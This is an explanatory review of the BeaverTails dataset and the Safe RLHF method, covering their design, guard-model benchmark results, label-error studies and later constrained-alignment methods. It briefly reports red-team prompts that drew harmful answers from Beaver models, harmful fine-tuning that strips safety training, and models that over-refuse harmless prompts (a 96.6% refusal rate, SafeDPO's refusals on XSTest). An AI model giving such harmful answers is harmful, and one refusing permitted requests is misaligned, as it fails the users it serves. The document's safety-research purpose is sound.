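# The reception and influence of BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, co-authored by Mickel Liu

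## What BeaverTails and Safe RLHF proposed

BeaverTails is a dataset of human judgements about how AI chatbots answer risky questions, and Safe RLHF is a method for training a chatbot on such judgements. Both came out in 2023 from PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University. Both propose that people should judge an answer's helpfulness separately from its harmfulness, and that training should also keep the two judgements separate. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released *BeaverTails* in July and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) released a preprint of *Safe RLHF* in October 2023 and published the final version at ICLR, another machine-learning conference.

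Mickel Liu worked on both papers. On BeaverTails, Liu is listed second of ten authors and is a joint first author with Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai. The three contributed equally and are listed in random order. On Safe RLHF, Liu is sixth of eight authors and is not among the four who share equal credit (Dai, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun and Ji). Liu took a master's degree at Peking University and went on to a doctorate at the University of Washington.

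### Why one score causes trouble

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to turn a language model into a usable assistant. Developers sample several answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that only the gap between two numbers matters:

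P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(R(answer 1) − R(answer 2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. In the last step, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

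A single score works well enough for most prompts, but badly when someone asks for something dangerous. A flat refusal is about as safe as an answer can be, but it is useless to the person who asked. An annotator who has to pick one overall winner must weigh helpfulness against risk, and another annotator may weigh them differently. The reward model then learns a mix of the two in proportions nobody chose, and developers cannot separate them afterwards.

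Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants help becoming a serial killer. Answer A briefly refuses, saying that the assistant gives no advice on illegal activities. Answer B opens with the need for careful planning, patience and a strong mental state. B ranks above A on helpfulness because it does what the user asked in some detail, but A ranks above B on harmlessness. An annotator can record both rankings only if the two preferences are collected separately.

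### How the group built BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues took most of the questions from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had published after a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They took others from a safety test set for Chinese language models. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and ended up with more than 28,000 prompts, averaging about 14 words each.

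For the first release, they asked Alpaca-7B about 7,700 of these questions. Alpaca-7B is a seven-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. They sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 1.5, a high setting that makes the output more varied. Alpaca suited the purpose because it was not very safe and would give both harmful and harmless answers to the same question, which a dataset of comparisons needs.

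About 70 paid crowdworkers then annotated the results in two stages. In the first, they checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm. These included hate speech, violence, privacy violation and self-harm, as well as less obvious categories such as controversial politics and false statements about law or safety. Annotators labeled a pair "safe" only if they found no risk in any category.

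The dataset's most unusual choice is to label the question and answer together. A conventional moderation filter scores each utterance separately, and would often reject the question before the model could reply. Ji and colleagues instead told annotators that an appropriate answer can remove the risk in a dangerous question. A question about how to shoplift, followed by a warning that theft is illegal, is a safe pair. If a user expresses prejudice against an ethnic group and the model agrees, the pair is unsafe. Under the written guidelines, an answer to a prejudiced question must rebut, oppose or discourage the prejudice to count as safe. A factual error alone does not make a pair unsafe unless it concerns personal safety, law or morality. For example, the guidelines label as "safe" an answer that confuses the events of 6 January 2021 with a Ukrainian election.

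In the second stage, annotators saw one question with several answers, each with a safety label, and ranked the answers twice. For helpfulness, they were to ignore law and morality, so if a user asked for a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan ranked higher. For harmlessness, they had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one and put first the answer that best removed the risk in the question. A bare refusal counted as safe, but an answer that added guidance, facts or the legal position ranked above it. The harmlessness ranking therefore rewarded some kinds of usefulness, so the two scales were not fully independent.

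The researchers split annotation into two stages because their original process had failed. For the first two weeks, annotators did everything in one pass, and the researchers rejected every batch. The two groups could not agree on what a harmless reply to a harmful question looks like. Because a harmlessness ranking means little when the safety label it depends on is wrong, much of the ranking data was unusable. Breaking the safety judgement into 14 yes-or-no questions raised agreement in the quality checks by about 15%.

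The group published two versions:

| | BeaverTails-30k | BeaverTails-330k |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Different question-answer pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Safety labels | 30,207 | 333,963 |
| Share labelled unsafe | 57.32% | 55.36% |
| Comparisons on each ranking | 30,144 | 361,903 |

The figure of 333,963 for the larger version of BeaverTails counts labels. It covers just under 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs, each labelled by an average of 3.34 crowdworkers. In the smaller version, only one person labelled each pair.

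Both versions carry a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which allows anyone to reuse and adapt the data with credit, but not commercially. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that the same data could train a deliberately harmful assistant. The group later released a similar dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues), with 265,000 question-answer pairs, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Its name is easy to confuse with Safe RLHF, which is the training method.

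### Safe RLHF step by step

The method begins with two scoring models instead of one. The reward model learns from the helpfulness ranking in the ordinary way. For each pair of answers, training minimises

−log σ(R(more helpful) − R(less helpful))

which is small when the preferred answer has the clearly higher score.

The cost model learns from the harmlessness ranking, with the direction reversed so that a higher number means more harm. Here comparisons alone are not enough. They fix only the gaps between scores: add ten to every cost and each gap stays the same, so no particular value marks the point where safe answers end and unsafe ones begin. A limit on harm needs such a point. Dai and colleagues get it from the safety labels. They write s = +1 for an unsafe answer and s = −1 for a safe one, and add a classification term to the loss:

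−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(answer 1)) − log σ(s₂ · C(answer 2))

The added terms push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. They can also be read as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Every unsafe answer is more harmful than this imaginary one and every safe answer is less harmful, so the cost model still fits the Bradley-Terry form.

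Safe RLHF reports that adding the extra terms to a cost model trained on first-round data raised the share of scores whose sign matched the safety label from 55.4%, little better than chance, to 95.62%. The terms also raised the model's accuracy in predicting the ranking itself from 69.5% to 74.47%.

With both models trained, the language model can learn from them. Ideally it would earn the highest possible reward while every single answer it gives costs zero or less. Dai and colleagues judged that guarantee too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a condition on the average:

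maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The number d is a safety margin. With d at 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. Safe RLHF set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two. The conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint.

The margin helps, but the constraint still limits only the average cost. Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6. The mean is −3, so the model passes even though one answer in ten is harmful. This expected-cost constraint is the weakest part of the design, and Safe RLHF deliberately accepted it because of what the training algorithm could handle.

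To solve the problem the authors use a standard technique for constrained optimisation, the Lagrangian method, which folds the limit into the objective as a penalty:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ) ]

θ stands for the language model's parameters, J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus d. The multiplier λ works as the price of harm, and training alternates between updating the model and updating the price. The rule for the price is

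ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J_C

where α is a small step size and a running average of recent costs serves as the estimate of J_C. If answers are too harmful on average, J_C is positive and λ rises, so the next updates weigh harm more heavily. Once the model meets the limit, J_C turns negative, λ falls and helpfulness gets more of the weight. With λ at 1 and α at 0.04, the values at the start of the third round, an average cost two points over the limit lifts λ to about 1.08 in one step, and two points under the limit lowers it to about 0.92. Nobody has to choose the exchange rate between help and harm in advance, and the authors reported better results this way than with any of the seven fixed weights they tried.

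### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the whole cycle three times, starting from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they sampled new answers from the latest model, had crowdworkers annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and then fine-tuned the language model. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that had worked. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, for instance, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then discussed concealed knives and semi-automatic guns in the same reply.

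Annotating and checking the data took roughly three weeks per round, while training took 10 to 20 hours. The labels cost about $70,000 in all.

On the evaluation set used in Safe RLHF, crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In head-to-head comparisons, human judges also rated Beaver-v3 above Alpaca-7B by 364 points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, measured in Elo, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 364-point lead means winning about nine comparisons in ten. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness.

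The drop in harmful answers is too big to be noise, but the researchers chose the test prompts, and their own crowdworkers flagged the harmful answers. The prompts came from three places: questions written for the researchers' 14 harm categories, open-source prompts held out of training, and a tenth of their red-team attacks. The 2.45% therefore measures how well the model had learned this group's idea of harm, on single questions much like the ones it had trained on. It is a poor guide to how the model would handle a long conversation or an attack written by someone outside the group. Ji and colleagues had tried an early version of the method in the BeaverTails paper, and printed several failures of their own fine-tuned model at a sampling temperature of 1.0, including a reply to a question about self-harm that discussed how deep a cut should be. They found that a temperature close to zero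 made such replies much rarer.

Alpaca-7B was also small and easy to improve, since more than half its answers on this test were harmful before the training. It was already dated when the paper appeared. The authors noted that its base model predated Llama 2 and that the newer model would probably do better. The three-round result is now very little evidence of how safe a current model is or how much the same training would improve its safety.

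## BeaverTails as training data and test set, and the dispute over its labels

The Beaver models are long out of date, but researchers still use the labels behind them, mainly for guard models, which classify a prompt or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe so that a developer can block the harmful ones. BeaverTails suits this use because each label covers a question and its answer together, and a guard model that checks a chatbot's output has to classify the answer in the context of the question.

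### What the guard scores measure

Papers on guard models mostly report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that the annotators called unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe answers that the guard flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ji and colleagues trained their guard model, BeaverDam-7B, on BeaverTails alone. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, compared it with GPT-4, several open guards and their own model, WildGuard. BeaverDam had the highest score on both test sets from PKU-Alignment. On HarmBench, where nearly all the answers come from attacks on chatbots, it scored 58.4 and GPT-4 scored 86.1. BeaverDam had learned what PKU-Alignment's annotators call unsafe, and much of that did not carry over to data from other groups.

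Guard papers call the second PKU test set, which consists of paired answers with safety labels, "SafeRLHF" after the training method. Rao and colleagues credit it to Dai and colleagues, while the Qwen team at Alibaba, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), credits the later PKU-SafeRLHF paper. It is therefore unclear whether everyone uses the same release.

The Qwen team otherwise kept close to Rao and colleagues' settings. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by Zhinan Liu rather than Mickel Liu, used test sets of the same size. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) followed the Qwen team's method and reprinted that team's scores for rival systems.

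| Guard | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on SafeRLHF | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 67.1 | 48.4 | Rao and colleagues |
| BeaverDam-7B | 89.9 | 72.1 | Rao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 86.1 | 67.9 | Rao and colleagues |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 64.2 | Rao and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.6 | 42.5 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 86.6 | 70.5 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
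| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 85.5 | 64.2 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| OpenGuardrails | 85.3 | 95.4 | Wang and Li |
| CoLaGuard-8B | 86.6 | 71.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| RealGuard-8B | 87.4 | 72.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Flagging every answer | 72.9 | 66.7 | Calculated from the test sets' make-up |

The bottom row is a useful comparison for the others. Rao and colleagues' BeaverTails sample has 1,733 unsafe answers and 1,288 safe ones, and their SafeRLHF sample has 1,000 of each. A guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall on both and would score 66.7 on SafeRLHF, more than WildGuard does. WildGuard may still be useful, since a guard with 75% precision and 60% recall would also score 66.7 on SafeRLHF but would classify about 70% of the answers correctly instead of 50%. But F1 gives no direct credit for leaving safe answers unflagged, so these scores make the guards look better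 than they are.

### Why the second test is harder

The most likely reason for the gap between the two tests is how Rao and colleagues chose the items. In an ordinary sample, some prompts have only harmful answers and others only harmless ones, so a guard can classify many answers correctly from the prompt alone. For SafeRLHF, they kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, so the prompt doesn't help. This selection probably also picks up labelling mistakes, since a prompt with two equally bad answers qualifies if an annotator marks one of them safe.

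Differences in policy explain a smaller part. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. The Qwen team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one inclined to label content unsafe and one inclined to label it safe. It then labelled an item controversial if the two models trained on the other half disagreed about it. Strict mode counts these items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe. The 8B model scores 6.3 points higher in strict mode than in loose mode on SafeRLHF, but only 1.1 points higher on BeaverTails. Even in strict mode, it scores 16 points lower on SafeRLHF than on BeaverTails.

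A small test in *CourtGuard*, by Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), supports the idea that item selection matters most. They drew 180 items each from PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. On the PKU-SafeRLHF sample, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 both reached an F1 of 88, compared with 64.2 and 45.2 in the Qwen team's tests. On the BeaverTails sample they scored 88 and 68, close to their usual results. With so few items, a few points mean little, but chance cannot explain the 43-point difference for Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

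OpenGuardrails scores 95.4 on SafeRLHF but an ordinary 85.3 on BeaverTails. The model's size, which Wang and Li stress (14 billion parameters before compression), is a poor explanation for the gap. The two test sets share prompts and come from the same research group, so a guard that had learned the group's standard of harm should do well on both. The model may have trained on some of the test answers, or Wang and Li may have drawn an easier sample of SafeRLHF. They disclose neither the training data nor how they chose the items, so the cause is unknown. In their headline comparison, OpenGuardrails leads the best Qwen3Guard model by 8 points across four English answer tests, but the lead falls to about 2 without SafeRLHF.

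Training overlap also affects the ordinary scores. RealGuard's training data includes the BeaverTails training set, though not SafeRLHF, so its 87.4 partly reflects training on labels from the same annotators. WildGuard was not trained on BeaverTails answers, but some of its training prompts came from the same Anthropic collections that supplied most of the BeaverTails questions. When Rao and colleagues removed the prompts they had taken from existing annotator-written datasets, WildGuard's average score on four public answer tests fell from 82.4 to 76.4.

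### Labels for pairs cannot grade prompts

A BeaverTails label records whether an answer dealt safely with a question, not whether the question was safe to ask. Although the dataset has thousands of risky questions, dropping the answers and keeping the labels would produce a meaningless test for prompts. A question about shoplifting would count as safe if the original answer was a warning and unsafe if it was a set of tips.

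In Rao and colleagues' SafeRLHF sample, every prompt appears once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one. A classifier that saw only the prompt would have to give the same verdict both times, so it would be right exactly half the time. The problem is less extreme in BeaverTails as a whole, but it can still arise because the dataset averages about six different answers per prompt.

The Qwen team found that labels differ more between test sets for prompts than for answers, and suspected a difference in philosophy. Some datasets allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will handle them, while others block them even if the reply might have been harmless. This choice did not arise for BeaverTails because its annotators always had an answer to judge.

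### Uses beyond filtering

Researchers also use BeaverTails to study harmful fine-tuning, which undoes a model's safety training by training it further on harmful examples. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, filtered the dataset down to 18,106 samples for work on a defence that tries to remove the model's internal information about harmful content, which such training would otherwise recover. Studies of this kind often report a "harmful score", the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. A lower score is better, but its accuracy depends on the classifier, and a classifier trained on BeaverTails inherits that dataset's mistakes and gaps.

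Others have paired BeaverTails prompts with new answers. The Qwen team gave prompts from the test set to newer models that write out their reasoning before replying, then had people label the reasoning and the replies. WildGuard scored 71.4 on this set, 13 points below its BeaverTails score in the same comparison, while Qwen3Guard-8B scored 84.0. This is a sensible way to update the test, since answers sampled from Alpaca-7B in 2023 poorly represent what guard models classify today. The Qwen team also machine-translated BeaverTails into Chinese for testing, and Wang and Li included a Chinese version in a public collection of 97,000 samples.

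Guard models now help to train chatbots as well as filter their output, so their errors matter more. When the Qwen team rewarded a four-billion-parameter model only for answers that Qwen3Guard classified as safe, its refusal rate on a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing brought the rate down to 5.3%. WildGuard classified 98.1% of the resulting model's answers as safe, but a larger Qwen model classified only 86.5% as safe on the same test.

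### How many labels are wrong

Ji and colleagues reported 81.68% agreement on safety labels. Random labelling at the dataset's rate of about 55% unsafe would produce agreement about half the time, so this result is decent but not high. Rao and colleagues also found the task hard. GPT-4's labels matched the majority vote of their human annotators on 92% of prompts but only 82% of answers. The three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 on whether an answer was harmful, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

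Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, tried to find the wrong labels automatically. They used a language model to turn each question-answer pair into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. They assumed that close neighbours should have the same true label. They counted how often neighbours' recorded labels agree and used this to estimate how often annotators mislabel each kind of item. They then scored each item by how well its label matched its neighbours' labels and flagged the worst matches.

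The method flagged 6.96% of labels in BeaverTails and 4.46% in the Safe RLHF data. In one flagged pair, which annotators had marked unsafe, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the assistant replies that this cannot be done legally. The method also flagged a list of insults for French people that annotators had marked safe.

Zhu and colleagues had human workers recheck only a sample of online comments from a different dataset, and they report no such check of these errors in BeaverTails. The method may also be less reliable on BeaverTails, because it can mistake a correct label for an error when neighbouring answers are labelled differently. Two answers to the same dangerous question are likely to be neighbours because they share much of their wording, but BeaverTails was built partly to show that one can be safe and the other unsafe.

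The benefit of cleaning is similarly uncertain. Zhu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original BeaverTails labels and another on the corrected labels, and these were 88.44% and 92.14% accurate. But each was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the second had an easier test. On items where the original and corrected labels agreed, the classifiers were 91.64% and 92.05% accurate.

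On the other hand, the true error rate could be higher than the reported one. By the method's estimates, annotators marked 15.4% of safe pairs as unsafe and 11.1% of unsafe pairs as safe, and Zhu and colleagues describe their cleaning as conservative. If those rates are roughly right, a guard that never made a mistake would score only about 88 or 89 on BeaverTails, because its correct answers would count as errors wherever the label was wrong. The best guards already score about that. A guard that scores higher, as BeaverDam does, may have learned to repeat the annotators' errors. The same calculation for the Safe RLHF data gives a ceiling of about 88, which makes OpenGuardrails' 95.4 look even stranger unless its test items were more accurately labelled than the rest.

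The Zhu study also flagged 15.11% of labels in Anthropic's Harmless dataset, about twice the share it flagged in BeaverTails, but the two figures are not a fair comparison of labelling quality. Anthropic's annotators had only said which of two conversations was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful or neither was. When they kept the pairs together, the method flagged 5.4%.

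### "Safer" does not mean "safe"

The same confusion affects training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took 43,452 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the "chosen" answer in each pair over the "rejected" one. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge each answer against a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment, and it classified 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe.

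Suppose a user asks how to make a weapon and gets two replies, one with vague instructions and the other with exact ones. The vague reply is safer, so an annotator correctly ranks it first, but it is still harmful. DPO uses only the ranking, so training on this pair would teach the model to prefer vague instructions without showing it a refusal. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, so they can have kept at most 17.8% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

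They describe the safety labels as "effectively inverted", which goes too far. When both answers are harmful, ranking the less harmful one first is still correct. The dataset also records separately whether each answer is safe, so a developer can remove the pairs in which both are harmful without using another AI model. The problem comes from using the ranking alone, which doesn't show whether either answer is safe. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from both the ranking and the separate safety record for this reason.

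The 82.2% figure for unsafe chosen answers should be treated with caution. If the chosen answer is the safer of the two, the rejected answers should be unsafe at least as often, so GPT-4o-mini must have rated more than four in five of all the answers unsafe. Human annotators marked about 55% of BeaverTails question-answer pairs unsafe. The answers in this later dataset may be worse, or the AI judge may be stricter than the annotators. The figure could also be this high if "chosen" came from the helpfulness ranking, where annotators had to rank a detailed criminal plan above a refusal.

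Kumar and colleagues report that their new training method produced large safety gains over an ordinary DPO baseline trained on the same cleaned pairs. This comparison is evidence for the method, but it does not measure how much the cleaning helped.

### Whose judgement the labels record

All these corrections assume that each answer has a right label that a careful person would find. That is reasonable for instructions to build a bomb, but much less so for "controversial politics" or discrimination, which are also among the 14 BeaverTails categories. The Qwen team argues that safety policies naturally differ between cultures and applications.

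The more than 70 crowdworkers who labelled BeaverTails were college-educated and had similar cultural backgrounds. The paper's abstract calls their comparisons "expert", which overstates their qualifications. They were trained in the guidelines, but a college education does not qualify someone to judge whether advice about drug doses or criminal law is dangerous. Their similar backgrounds also make the 81.68% agreement rate harder to interpret. They may have agreed because an answer was plainly harmful or because they shared an assumption, and the rate does not distinguish between the two.

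Ji and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to recruit a more diverse pool. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the group instead used 28 full-time annotators with AI assistance. The labels probably became more consistent, because a small permanent team can discuss hard cases and apply the rules the same way every time. PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels also help with the problem Kumar and colleagues raised, because they can separate a mildly harmful answer from a very harmful one without calling either safe. But 28 people cannot represent a wider range of views than 70 unless they are chosen for that purpose, and AI assistance may make their judgements more alike.

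## Methods that keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate

Many researchers keep Safe RLHF's separate judgements of helpfulness and harm but try to improve how models learn from them. PKU-Alignment kept this separation in 2025 when it extended the method to models that take images as well as text. Its image dataset, BeaverTails-V, has separate rankings for helpfulness and safety, and the training method, Safe RLHF-V, again uses a reward model and a cost model. Outside groups have changed more, including the limit on average cost.

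### Limits on more than the average

Safe RLHF limits the average harm score, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. It can also happen across categories of harm. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) describe models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories. Their method gives each category its own safety margin.

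Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average but ask how sure a developer can be of it. A model may seem to meet the limit only because the sampled answers happened to be good ones. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

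average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit, and K grows when the developer wants more confidence or has fewer samples. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the algorithm calculates an upper bound on its true average cost:

average cost + t × (standard deviation of cost) / √m

where m is the number of held-out answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model. At 90% confidence, the chance of returning a model whose true average is over the limit is at most 10%. The proof assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones, and an attacker's prompts may not.

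With the ten answers in the example above, the upper bound is about +1.1 and the model fails. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise, so with 4,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound drops to about −0.05. The model then passes even though 400 of the answers are harmful, because the bound applies only to the average.

The experiments are encouraging but small. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so these trials did not show whether the test would catch a bad model. In single runs at five limits, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest and HC-RLHF met all five. When GPT-4 judged the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won by 46% to 29% on harmlessness and 55% to 30% on helpfulness. The gain in helpfulness is odd, because tightening a limit cannot raise the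 best achievable reward. It may come from HC-RLHF's reinforcement learning algorithm, which is simpler than PPO.

Members of the same lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later went beyond the average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose RAD, which sorts a model's answers from least to most harmful and compares them, rank by rank, with those of a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any rank. RAD's actual constraint is looser:

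∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at rank q, which runs from 0 for the safest answer to 1 for the most harmful. The weights w set how much each rank counts, and κ is the improvement the developer requires. One choice of weights, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the worst tenth of answers. In the example above, the worst tenth is the one answer with a cost of 8, so the result is 8 however safe the other nine are.

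The constraint adds up the improvements and ignores ranks where the new model got worse. With equal weights, it is weaker than a limit on average cost. A model that cuts its average cost by κ always passes, but a model might also pass if its safe answers became much safer while its worst answers became more harmful. RAD's guarantee of lower risk holds fully only if no rank got worse, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typically close to true by the end of training. The constraint is also relative to the reference model, so the worst tenth of answers can remain harmful if the reference model's worst tenth was bad enough.

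They tested RAD on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with BeaverTails preferences. The cost model rated 55% of the reference model's answers as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. RAD reached only 92% with equal weights, and a version that used a single rank reached 88% and varied widely between runs. The paper describes RAD models as consistently safer than Safe RLHF, but these last two results contradict that. Emphasising the worst answers seems to help. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a version whose weights rise exponentially towards the worst answers won 28% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 20%, with the rest tied. The CVaR version won 29% and lost 25%, a difference within the variation between runs, and the reward model rated it less helpful than Safe RLHF.

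### Guarantees about a score

All these guarantees concern the cost model's scores, and HC-RLHF's proof holds whether or not those scores measure harm. If the cost model gives harmful answers low scores, perhaps because it learned from wrong labels, the method can certify a harmful model.

HC-RLHF also has a problem with its zero point. Safe RLHF adds terms based on the safety labels to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Chittepu and colleagues see these terms as a way to "artificially inflate" the scores of harmful answers, so they leave them out and train on comparisons alone. Dai and colleagues had found that without the terms, the sign of the score matches the safety label little more often than chance. Even if a developer is confident that the average cost is below zero, that result therefore has no clear meaning in terms of harm.

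RAD's cost model also learns from comparisons. The 93% and 97% figures above depend on its zero point being meaningful, although RAD's constraint does not, because it compares one model's costs with another's. The HarmBench results are better evidence because a separate model did the judging.

### Safety without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF is also cumbersome. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, do without its reward model, its cost model and its reinforcement learning. SafeDPO trains on pairs of answers, as ordinary DPO does, but edits the pairs beforehand:

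- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The method uses the helpfulness ranking and the safety labels, but not the harmlessness ranking.

The justification starts from the rule that Dai and colleagues had judged too hard to enforce, that every single answer must cost zero or less. Suppose every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity. The best possible model then gives unsafe answers zero probability and gives each safe answer a probability proportional to

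π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model, r is the helpfulness reward and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. Under this rule any safe answer beats any unsafe one, which is why the pairs swap. Two unsafe answers both have zero probability, so comparing them adds nothing.

Kim and colleagues prove that training on the edited pairs has the same ideal solution as the strict rule. The proof assumes correct safety labels, and a real training run may stop well short of the ideal. They therefore add a margin, Δ, to push safe and unsafe answers further apart during training. *BSO* (2026), a paper on a rival method, calls the margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the original objective. The description is fair, although Kim and colleagues also prove that the margin leaves the ideal solution unchanged.

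Most of the benefit comes from swapping. When the researchers deleted pairs with an unsafe winner, a PKU-Alignment cost model rated 50.5% of the resulting model's answers safe, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. Both methods stop the model from learning to prefer the unsafe answer, but swapping also teaches it to prefer the safe one.

Five human annotators found SafeDPO about level with Safe RLHF. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. Matching the older method with so much less machinery is a useful result. The two differed more on XSTest, which mixes dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 was the judge:

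| Training method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Safe answers to dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| DPO with unsafe winners deleted | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, and Safe RLHF refused 8. But Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 31 of the 200 dangerous prompts, and SafeDPO gave none. For a public chatbot that gets mostly ordinary questions, SafeDPO's extra refusals could easily be a bigger problem than Safe RLHF's unsafe answers.

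*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) introduces SACPO, which trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety. SACPO did slightly better than Safe RLHF on both measures. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that keeps a limit on harmfulness but trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three.

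SafeDPO was also too cautious in an outside test. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF. SafeDPO and ordinary DPO were among the safest methods, but they refused more harmless prompts and gave worse answers to general questions. One likely cause is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Training can widen the gap while making both answers less likely, which shifts probability to other text that nobody has rated. Cherednichenko and Klypa add a penalty that keeps each answer's probability near its starting value, and report similar safety with fewer refusals. They tuned their own method's settings but used the published defaults for the other methods, so the comparison probably favors theirs.

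### Proofs about the training run

Dai and colleagues gave no proof of how quickly Safe RLHF approaches a good solution, or whether it does. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, supply one for two related algorithms. "Primal-dual" means that training alternates between updating the model and updating the price of harm, as Safe RLHF does. Both algorithms learn from people's judgements directly, without a reward or cost model. For the faster one, the average shortfall in helpfulness is at most of the order of

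1/√T + L·√(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

T is the number of updates, M is the number of people who judge each item, and H is the length of the sampled conversations. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later turns count less, and L is a constant that depends on how people's choices reflect quality. More updates, more judges per item and longer conversations each shrink one term of the bound. The same bound applies to the violation of the safety limit.

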